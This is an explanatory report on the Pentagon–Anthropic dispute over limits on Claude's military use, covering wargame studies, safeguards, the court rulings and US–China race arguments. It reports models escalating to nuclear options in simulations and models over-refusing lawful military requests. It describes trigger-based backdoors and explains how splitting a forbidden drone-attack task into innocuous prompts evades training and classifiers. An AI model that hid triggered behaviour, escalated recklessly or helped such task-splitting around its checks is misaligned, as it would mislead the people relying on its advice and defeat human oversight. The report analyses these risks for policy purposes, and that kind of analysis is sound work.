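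Neither study compared the models with people, but an earlier one found that models in a crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts. That study used models from 2024 or before, as did the experiment by Rivera and colleagues that started much of this research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in the Rivera experiment escalated to some degree and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models had similar results. The models in Payne's tournament are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. But several generations of models have tended to escalate, so it is unwise to assume that the latest ones do not.

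A language model that drafts a leader's options might include a nuclear threat more readily than a human staff would. This danger is more realistic than a model launching nuclear weapons itself, which no government proposes to allow. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to launch. Anthropic's two limits did not cover advice, so they would not have prevented a model from suggesting a nuclear threat.

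### Mistakes in intelligence and targeting

Most military work with these models is more routine. An analyst might ask for a summary of 40 reports on an air defence unit, or a ranked list of the unit's likely positions. The main risks are that the model gets a fact wrong, or makes one up instead of indicating that it lacks the information.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, both sides in Anthropic's case there accepted that models such as Claude can give answers that reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

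Public tests can measure how often a model invents an answer to a factual question, but the rate may be higher or lower in military work. Analysts usually give the model documents to work from, so it relies less on memory. But enemies hide their forces and plant false information, a problem that general knowledge tests don't include. Public data about an obscure Iranian unit is also scarce, so a model would more often lack the answer and might guess. The versions on classified networks may also behave differently.

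The wargames are no better as a guide to targeting, because choosing how far to escalate is a different task from telling a barracks from a school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is more relevant. It adapts the method of Rivera and colleagues to measure legal risk and moral harm in possible future conflict zones, using actions suited to modern warfare. But it too has models act as agents in a simulated conflict, whereas in Maven people are supposed to check what the model produces.

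The Pentagon has better evidence than any of these researchers. Before it approves a new version of Claude, the department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this procedure in its August ruling but gave no scores. If the scores are good, publishing even a rough summary would greatly strengthen the government's case.

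Supporters of military AI can fairly object that people make terrible mistakes too. In August 2021 an American drone crew and the analysts supporting it followed a car around Kabul for hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a terrorist. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A model that generated innocent explanations for the driver's stops might have prevented the strike. There appears to be no public comparison of targeting error rates with and without language models, so nobody outside the military can tell whether AI has made such mistakes more or less common.

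Speed complicates the comparison. If Sankar's figures are right, AI cuts the planning of 1,000 strikes from two weeks to a few hours. Suppose both methods choose the wrong building once in every hundred strikes. Each plan then contains ten mistakes, but with AI the military could make ten a day instead of ten every two weeks. Faster planning can also prevent mistakes, because intelligence goes out of date and a building that was empty last week may have families in it today. Staff could use the time they save to check targets, though a commander under pressure may prefer to add more.

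Users seem to like the models. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this in court. According to Michael, troops using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Such reports are good evidence that the tools save time but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because users don't complain about invented facts they fail to notice.

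On the present evidence, Amodei was right to oppose letting a language model attack without a person's approval. A model that changes its advice when someone repeats the question should not decide alone whether to attack. The evidence does not support keeping models out of intelligence work, and Anthropic never asked for that.

### The three layers of safeguards

The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection against misuse. Suppose a customer asks it to control a group of armed drones and attack whatever looks hostile.

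Anthropic first trains the model so that it tends to follow human values and will probably refuse a harmful request. If it does not, separate real-time monitoring software may detect the request and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that forbids certain applications, and Anthropic can take action against those who break it.

Much less of this applies to Claude Gov. Anthropic still trains the model, but the real-time software can only keep records, and the usage policy depends entirely on the contract.

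| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models on classified networks, as OpenAI describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests | Remains, with fewer refusals of classified material | Remains. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
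| Usage terms | Full commercial restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with no technical enforcement | Contract limits, with security-cleared OpenAI staff working alongside users |

So training is the only safeguard in Claude Gov that could stop a forbidden request when it is made, and it is easy to get around. An engineer could divide the drone task into parts. One prompt asks which vehicles in an image are military, another asks for a ranking by threat, and a third asks for coordinates in a format that another program can read. Each is a normal request for intelligence analysis. The model cannot detect that the other program will fire at the coordinates without human approval.

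The contract still had some value. Large organisations mostly follow the agreements they sign, because their lawyers insist on it and employees sometimes report violations. The Pentagon evidently thought the terms mattered, since officials who planned to ignore the two limits could have accepted them and avoided a replacement that took seven months. But a breach on a secret network might never come to light, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon to disclose it.

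### Drift, backdoors and new versions

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael feared that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. He warned of "drift", in which the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

The first of these fears is based on a misunderstanding of how Claude works. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, set by its maker during training. The model uses these numbers to answer questions but does not change them, so a million prompts from military users would leave the file the same. Anthropic cannot update an installed Claude the way a phone company updates its software. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely. Anthropic also has no access to a model once that model is on a military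 network.

Even so, a model that never changes can become less accurate. If an enemy paints its vehicles differently or adopts new radio procedures, the model's knowledge of the old ones becomes misleading. This is a form of drift, but it comes from changes in the world, and new training data would correct it. A fixed model can also give different answers to the same question, because most systems add some randomness when they choose each word. This is one reason the answers in the nuclear study varied so much.

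"Backdoor" can mean a secret way into the system from outside, and the government has backed away from the claim that Anthropic had one. It can also mean a behaviour that the maker hides in the model during training. A company could in principle train a model to work normally until a certain phrase or date appears, then give subtly bad advice. Testers who never tried that phrase or date would not find the behaviour, and they could not find it by reading the model file, because nobody yet knows how to interpret most of the numbers in it.

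Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, relied on this possibility at an appeals court hearing in May. She said the software could contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

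Dunbar's answer is convincing for the version of Claude already in use, but it does not fully address the concern about the next version. Each new version reflects its maker's choices about data and training, most of which a customer cannot inspect. The Pentagon decides whether to install a new version and can keep the old one until testing is complete, but the old model falls behind in the meantime. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models makes the problem worse because it gives the makers frequent chances to change what the military relies on.

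This concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and it has not claimed that its own audit of Anthropic's technology found any tampering. Its remaining concern was that it did not trust the company. The appeals court majority did not need to find bad intent, because it looked at "what Anthropic does, not why", a phrase quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

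Using several suppliers would reduce the danger from a hidden behaviour, because staff could give the same task to two models and investigate any differences between their answers. Open-weight models would let the Pentagon do more of the training itself, although it would still inherit whatever the original maker had put in.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Refusals that a company has openly trained into a model are a much more common problem than hidden ones. The Pentagon tried to deal with them in its contract with OpenAI. A version of the agreement released to The Intercept, labelled P00003, calls for models with "minimal refusal rates".

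Whether OpenAI accepted this is in dispute. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final agreement leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released documents and the real contract.

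The papers leave little doubt that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but they do not establish whether OpenAI agreed to it. An agency can easily release the wrong draft, and the lawyer's first answer may have been careless.

The request is understandable because companies train their public models to refuse some questions about explosives, poisons and killing, which are normal subjects for a military planner. A medic who asks how a nerve agent affects the body needs an answer quickly. OpenAI could reduce such refusals by training the model on examples of legitimate military requests.

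A low refusal rate is still a poor target for a contract, because it does not distinguish between good and bad refusals. If a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, and 45 of those refusals are mistakes while the other five stop something illegal, training that removes only the mistakes lowers the rate to 0.5 per cent. Training that removes all 50 refusals lowers it to zero, which meets the contract's target better even though the model would then accept the five illegal requests. A more useful clause would set separate targets for lawful requests that the model wrongly refuses and unlawful ones that it accepts.

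### What OpenAI can do on a classified network

OpenAI promised in February not to supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models. It could keep this promise even if its models rarely refuse requests, since it can maintain other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI says that running its own classifiers in the cloud lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

If this works as OpenAI described, it is much better than a risk score that the supplier cannot read. But a classifier has the same difficulty as the model with a task split into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI also did not explain whether its classifiers can block a request on a classified network or only report it, or how much of the military's activity its staff can see. A few cleared employees could not read everything that thousands of analysts type, so they would depend on the classifiers to flag what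 to review.

The arrangement also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during a war, though it had no means of doing so. Yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI, which says it runs and updates the safety software around models that the military is using.

The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, but any supplier would face the same technical problem, which is that a safeguard that can stop a forbidden request can also stop a permitted one by mistake. A classifier strict enough to block an attack that no human has approved might also block an urgent request to shoot down a missile, and the crew would have no time to appeal.

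## Whether the government may exclude a company over its limits

The Pentagon may stop buying Claude whenever it likes, and Anthropic has not argued otherwise. The lawsuits concern the Pentagon's decision to go further and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. That designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the department, and it officially labelled an American firm a danger to national security. In September 2026 Anthropic was still the only American company with the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

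Two courts have reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and each court ruled on one of them. The wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement.

### The two statutes

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that global technology supply chains had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary must find a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. A typical case would be a foreign spy service bribing a factory to add a hidden circuit to a chip.

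Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The statute does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier first.

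The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any federal agency can use it, and it covers information technology in general. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". It also gives suppliers more protection. The agency must normally tell the company that it is considering an exclusion, give its reasons as far as security allows, and wait 30 days for a reply. In an urgent case, it can act first and complete these steps later. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge the result by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

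| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any federal agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology in general |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
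| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge under section 3252. She also reviewed the social media posts in which Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude and Hegseth banned military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic. She temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March. In August she ruled without a trial because the two sides agreed on the main facts.

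Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin relied mostly on what officials had written to establish the motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum described a "potentially manageable" negotiation that had turned into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

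The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the exclusion came only after it refused the contract terms. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years, and that no official had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that if this was the concern, Anthropic could not have avoided the exclusion by signing. Her last inference is weaker than her other points, because a company that fights hard for its limits might reasonably seem more likely to act on them than one that gives them up.

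Courts give the government more freedom over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this looser test did not apply because Hegseth's post covered dealings between private companies, and said Anthropic would have won under it too. She asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

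On the second claim, Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by taking away its right to compete for federal work without warning or a chance to reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". That court had held that the government must notify a company, share its unclassified evidence and hear the company's answer before labelling it a security risk, unless the government can show a particular need to act quickly. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange could have changed the outcome, because Michael assumed in his memorandum that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use, and the company could quickly have corrected him. The government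 also could not justify withholding the evidence on grounds of secrecy, because it later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252. Michael had written that it did, because restrictive contract terms gave the company an "operational veto". Lin read the statute as covering hidden attacks by an "adversary", and held that negotiating stubbornly does not make a company an adversary. She found no reason to expect a hidden attack from a company that had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

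The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time, provided the risk assessment instead of the Under Secretary for Intelligence. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but the Pentagon had not amended its regulations to allow this. Lin refused to treat the errors as harmless.

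The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote in his post, but it would not agree to an order blocking the ban. Lin thought contractors had good reason to take the post literally, because the Pentagon could quietly enforce it by not giving them new work.

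Anthropic lost one claim outright, that Trump's order to every agency violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. Lin held that the company had not shown a violation, since a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had mentioned the procurement laws only in passing. Her ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that a president may tell all agencies which software to avoid, provided the purpose is not to punish a critic. She found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they carried out this order. Five others won because they had taken only provisional steps.

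### Conduct that did not fit a fear of sabotage

Lin doubted that officials really believed Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Three days before the exclusion, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the military needed Claude. The law lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It is less certain that it could force a company to change its product or give up its terms, and the Pentagon never tested this.

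A product can be both essential and risky, and dependence on a supplier is more worrying if the customer distrusts it. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military makes little sense, because it would give the company a stronger motive for sabotage.

Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, in which he wrote that they were "very close" to a deal, is harder to explain. He had called Anthropic a "hostile party" two days earlier, and Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the email. The Pentagon might say that a deal would have removed the danger by removing the limits, but that would conflict with its argument to Lin that signing would not have removed the danger.

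The government also kept working with Anthropic elsewhere. In April the company offered its Mythos model to government partners for defensive work. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. News outlets reported around then that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

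The dates of the paperwork supported the same conclusion. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday. Only one supporting document predated the announcement, a contractor's background report on Anthropic dated 26 February, and it contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext. Thayer objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a real operational problem, but it is different from the sabotage that section 3252 describes.

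### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to take its challenge under the 2018 law directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition in case the new decision replaced the old one (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court joined the two petitions and rejected both on 25 September.

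Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a security risk. In his view, even a supplier with the best intentions can create the kind of risk the 2018 law covers.

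The wording of the law gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and someone can manipulate a product without malice. A practical argument is that a model's refusal of a lawful order during an operation creates the same problem for the commander whatever its maker intended.

At the hearing in May, Katsas had stressed that such models are unpredictable. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability to justify its limit on autonomous weapons. Because other labs' models are unpredictable too, this is a weak reason for excluding only one lab.

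On free speech, the majority held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. A customer can normally turn away a supplier that rejects its terms, even if the supplier has also criticised it in public. Retaliation was easier to find in the case before Lin, because the acts she was reviewing included angry posts by the president and Hegseth. The appeals court was judging only the formal determination under the 2018 law. But the Pentagon took its reasons largely from Michael's memorandum, which complained about Anthropic's statements to the press. That makes it hard to separate the refusal from the speech as neatly as the majority did.

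The majority also let the Pentagon act before hearing from Anthropic, on the ground that national security required urgent action. That is hard to reconcile with a phase-out of up to six months, during which the military expected the company to keep supplying Claude. The Pentagon could reply that a long phase-out has to start promptly, and that contractors would otherwise have built Claude into more systems. This would justify quickly halting new installations, but it hardly explains why Anthropic could not have had even a few days to respond.

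Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract. The examples in the statute favour her view. Sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction usually depend on the customer not knowing about them, whereas a limit written into a contract lets the customer refuse the deal. "Otherwise manipulate" would then mean similarly underhand conduct. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's wording suggests that it had different threats in mind.

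Henderson has the better argument about the usage policy, because the policy doesn't change the model and the Pentagon could read it before signing. The majority's position is stronger on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, because those do affect how the product works. If trained refusals are grounds for exclusion, though, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier lab. It would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not work, but the majority largely left the secretary to weigh such risks.

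### What the two rulings leave in force

The rulings can both stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. In early September, the government itself told the D.C. Circuit that the two determinations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If those two appeals courts have a disagreement about the Constitution, only the Supreme Court can resolve it.

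Lin's order cancelled the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on unrelated dealings. It also stopped civilian agencies from carrying out the president's directive. Those agencies may use Claude again, though nobody has to buy it. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains. Other agencies could invoke that law, but Anthropic's exclusion applies only to Pentagon contracts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in July.

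An aircraft maker can therefore use Claude in its accounts department and still sell to the Air Force. It cannot build Claude into software it supplies to the Pentagon for a covered system. It is less clear whether an engineer's use of Claude to draft a report or check some code for a military contract legally counts as using Claude to perform the contract. A cautious company may avoid such uses rather than take the risk.

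Lawyers have given contractors different advice as the case has developed. In April, JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* said they could do other business with Anthropic, because the government had retreated in court from Hegseth's wider ban. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many stop, the exclusion will have some of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down.

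### The cost to Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

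The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her March order already protected the company from most of the measures. She was right about the wider ban, but the exclusion under the 2018 law was in force throughout those months. The growth suggests that Anthropic can bear the narrower exclusion fairly easily. The company's billion-dollar estimates describe what would happen if the wider measures returned.

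Smaller contractors may have more trouble. Their trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said that some members would have to redesign products they sold to the government. A company that had used Claude to write part of its software did not know whether the product was still acceptable. Four of these associations, including TechNet, also filed the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) in Washington, arguing that the Pentagon had skipped steps the 2018 law requires. They have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but they also represent competitors of Anthropic that could profit from its exclusion.

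Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. This harm is difficult to measure because nobody can count the objections people keep to themselves. A rival lab could also draw the narrower lesson that it should negotiate its limits privately.

### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

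On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that the Pentagon had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with the court's earlier rulings. The Hesai decision is presumably one of those rulings, since it gave a Chinese company the right to an advance hearing that the majority did not give Anthropic.

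The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse expects one because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion, which would probably stay in force until the full court decided the case.

In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington. The appeal was still open in October, but it may no longer matter much because Lin has since replaced the temporary order with a permanent one. The government would normally have to appeal against the permanent order separately, and it is unclear whether it has. If the government lets her judgment stand, Hegseth's wider ban on dealings with Anthropic is over. Even then, a later secretary could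 still use the 2018 law to exclude a supplier over its limits, unless the full D.C. Circuit or Congress narrows that law.

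## The case for staying ahead of China

The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over two limits on the use of Claude, but both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. So do senior members of both parties in Congress.

This view appeals largely because a lead leaves choices open. The leading country can later slow down, share its technology or negotiate, and the countries behind it have to live with what it decides. Accepting this reasoning doesn't require certainty about how much AI will matter. The United States will have wasted a lot of money if AI matters less than expected, but falling behind may be impossible to correct if AI matters as much as the labs expect and China gets there first.

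The case for staying ahead still depends on what the leader would gain. Supporters cite four benefits, often in the same speech: military strength, a self-reinforcing research advantage, influence over the world's standards and values, and time to make AI safe. The arguments for these benefits rest on different assumptions, and pursuing one benefit sometimes calls for the opposite policy from pursuing another.

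### How a competition became a race

In a 2018 defence law, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. The Washington Times (2021) quoted its final report as saying that "we must win the AI competition" with China. Schmidt and the vice chairman, Robert Work, wrote in the commission's *Chair and vice chair letter* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told reporters that China was seriously threatening American technological predominance for the first time since the Second World War, according to Seapower (2021).

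In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence saw competition with China as a long contest between economies. It expected the country with the most resilient and productive economic base to lead the world. It also thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

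In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a much faster and more dangerous race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He wrote in the chapter *The free world must prevail* that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in this race.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The programme, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary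 would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained no specific investment plan, as Martina and Tong (2024) pointed out in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. A year later the commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

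The Trump administration described AI competition as a race, but wanted private companies to win it rather than a government-run project. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is subtitled "Winning the Race" and opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The text, annotated by researchers at a Washington think tank in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), compares the contest to the space race and promises the winner a "golden age". Under the plan, the government would remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and power plants, and persuade allies to use American technology.

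Officials and legislators repeated the message in 2026, though mostly about chips. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended export controls on chipmaking equipment, saying of the American lead that "it has to be sustained". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping that lead at a hearing the same month. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on chip smuggling by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that China's military must not get American AI technology. But she also wants to rein in "unlimited development"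 of AI at home, so supporting chip controls does not always mean wanting American labs to go faster.

### Military strength

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the military argument, based on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had a similar number of troops and tanks, or fewer. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in that time.

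Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the Manhattan Project proposal, made a more cautious historical point. He told Martina and Tong that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

The coalition's advantage in 1991 came from weapons it had already built and crews who knew how to use them. A year's lead in research is worth much less if it takes five years to turn a design into a fleet. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too, and that some attacks, such as hacking an enemy's command systems, need hardly any manufacturing.

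China's nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle, since a country that can destroy American cities is hard to defeat no matter how good America's drones are. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this as well, with better sensors that would find submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones that would sabotage missiles before launch. This is the most speculative step in his argument. It is also alarming, because a government that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack first. He concedes that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous".

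A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. AI already helps the military analyse intelligence and plan strikes, and the side that does this better will have an edge in a war over Taiwan. This is plausible, but it makes adopting AI at least as important as inventing it. The Pentagon official who works far faster with Claude at home than on government systems gets little benefit at work from the country's lead in models.

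### A lead that compounds

The second argument is that once AI systems can do much of the work of designing their successors, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be the difference between roughly human-level AI and something far beyond it. Michael Kuiken, another of the commissioners, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI. Amodei wrote more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models, and might be able to make that lead last.

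If AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in time could become a larger lead in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with China six months behind, and capability can be measured by a single number. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as China. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable. That larger gap could matter greatly in a crisis.

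The argument is incomplete because, by the same arithmetic, China still reaches each level six months later. For the lead to become permanent, the leader has to use its temporary superiority to stop China from catching up, or have something China cannot obtain, such as enough compute. Progress could also slow for both countries, for example if experiments have to wait for chips or electricity however clever the AI researchers are. China would then close the gap.

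Theft is a more immediate problem. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their main research ideas, or even a finished model. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own period of rapid improvement. This argument is therefore as much a reason for Washington to protect the labs as to speed them up, and Aschenbrenner wanted it to do both.

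### Standards and values

The White House relied most on the third argument. The Action Plan says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the chips, models, applications and developers that work together. For example, a hospital system in Brazil that builds its software on an American model will probably train its staff on it, buy compatible products and find it costly to switch.

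This worries Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. In the report, House committee chairmen compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

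For this argument, price and availability can matter more than having the best model, which favours releasing American open-weight models and selling chips and data centres widely. Janet Egan of CNAS described the plan as a move away from the Biden administration's emphasis on restricting chips and towards promoting American technology. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension in it, since publicly seeking "dominance" may make allies more nervous about depending on American suppliers.

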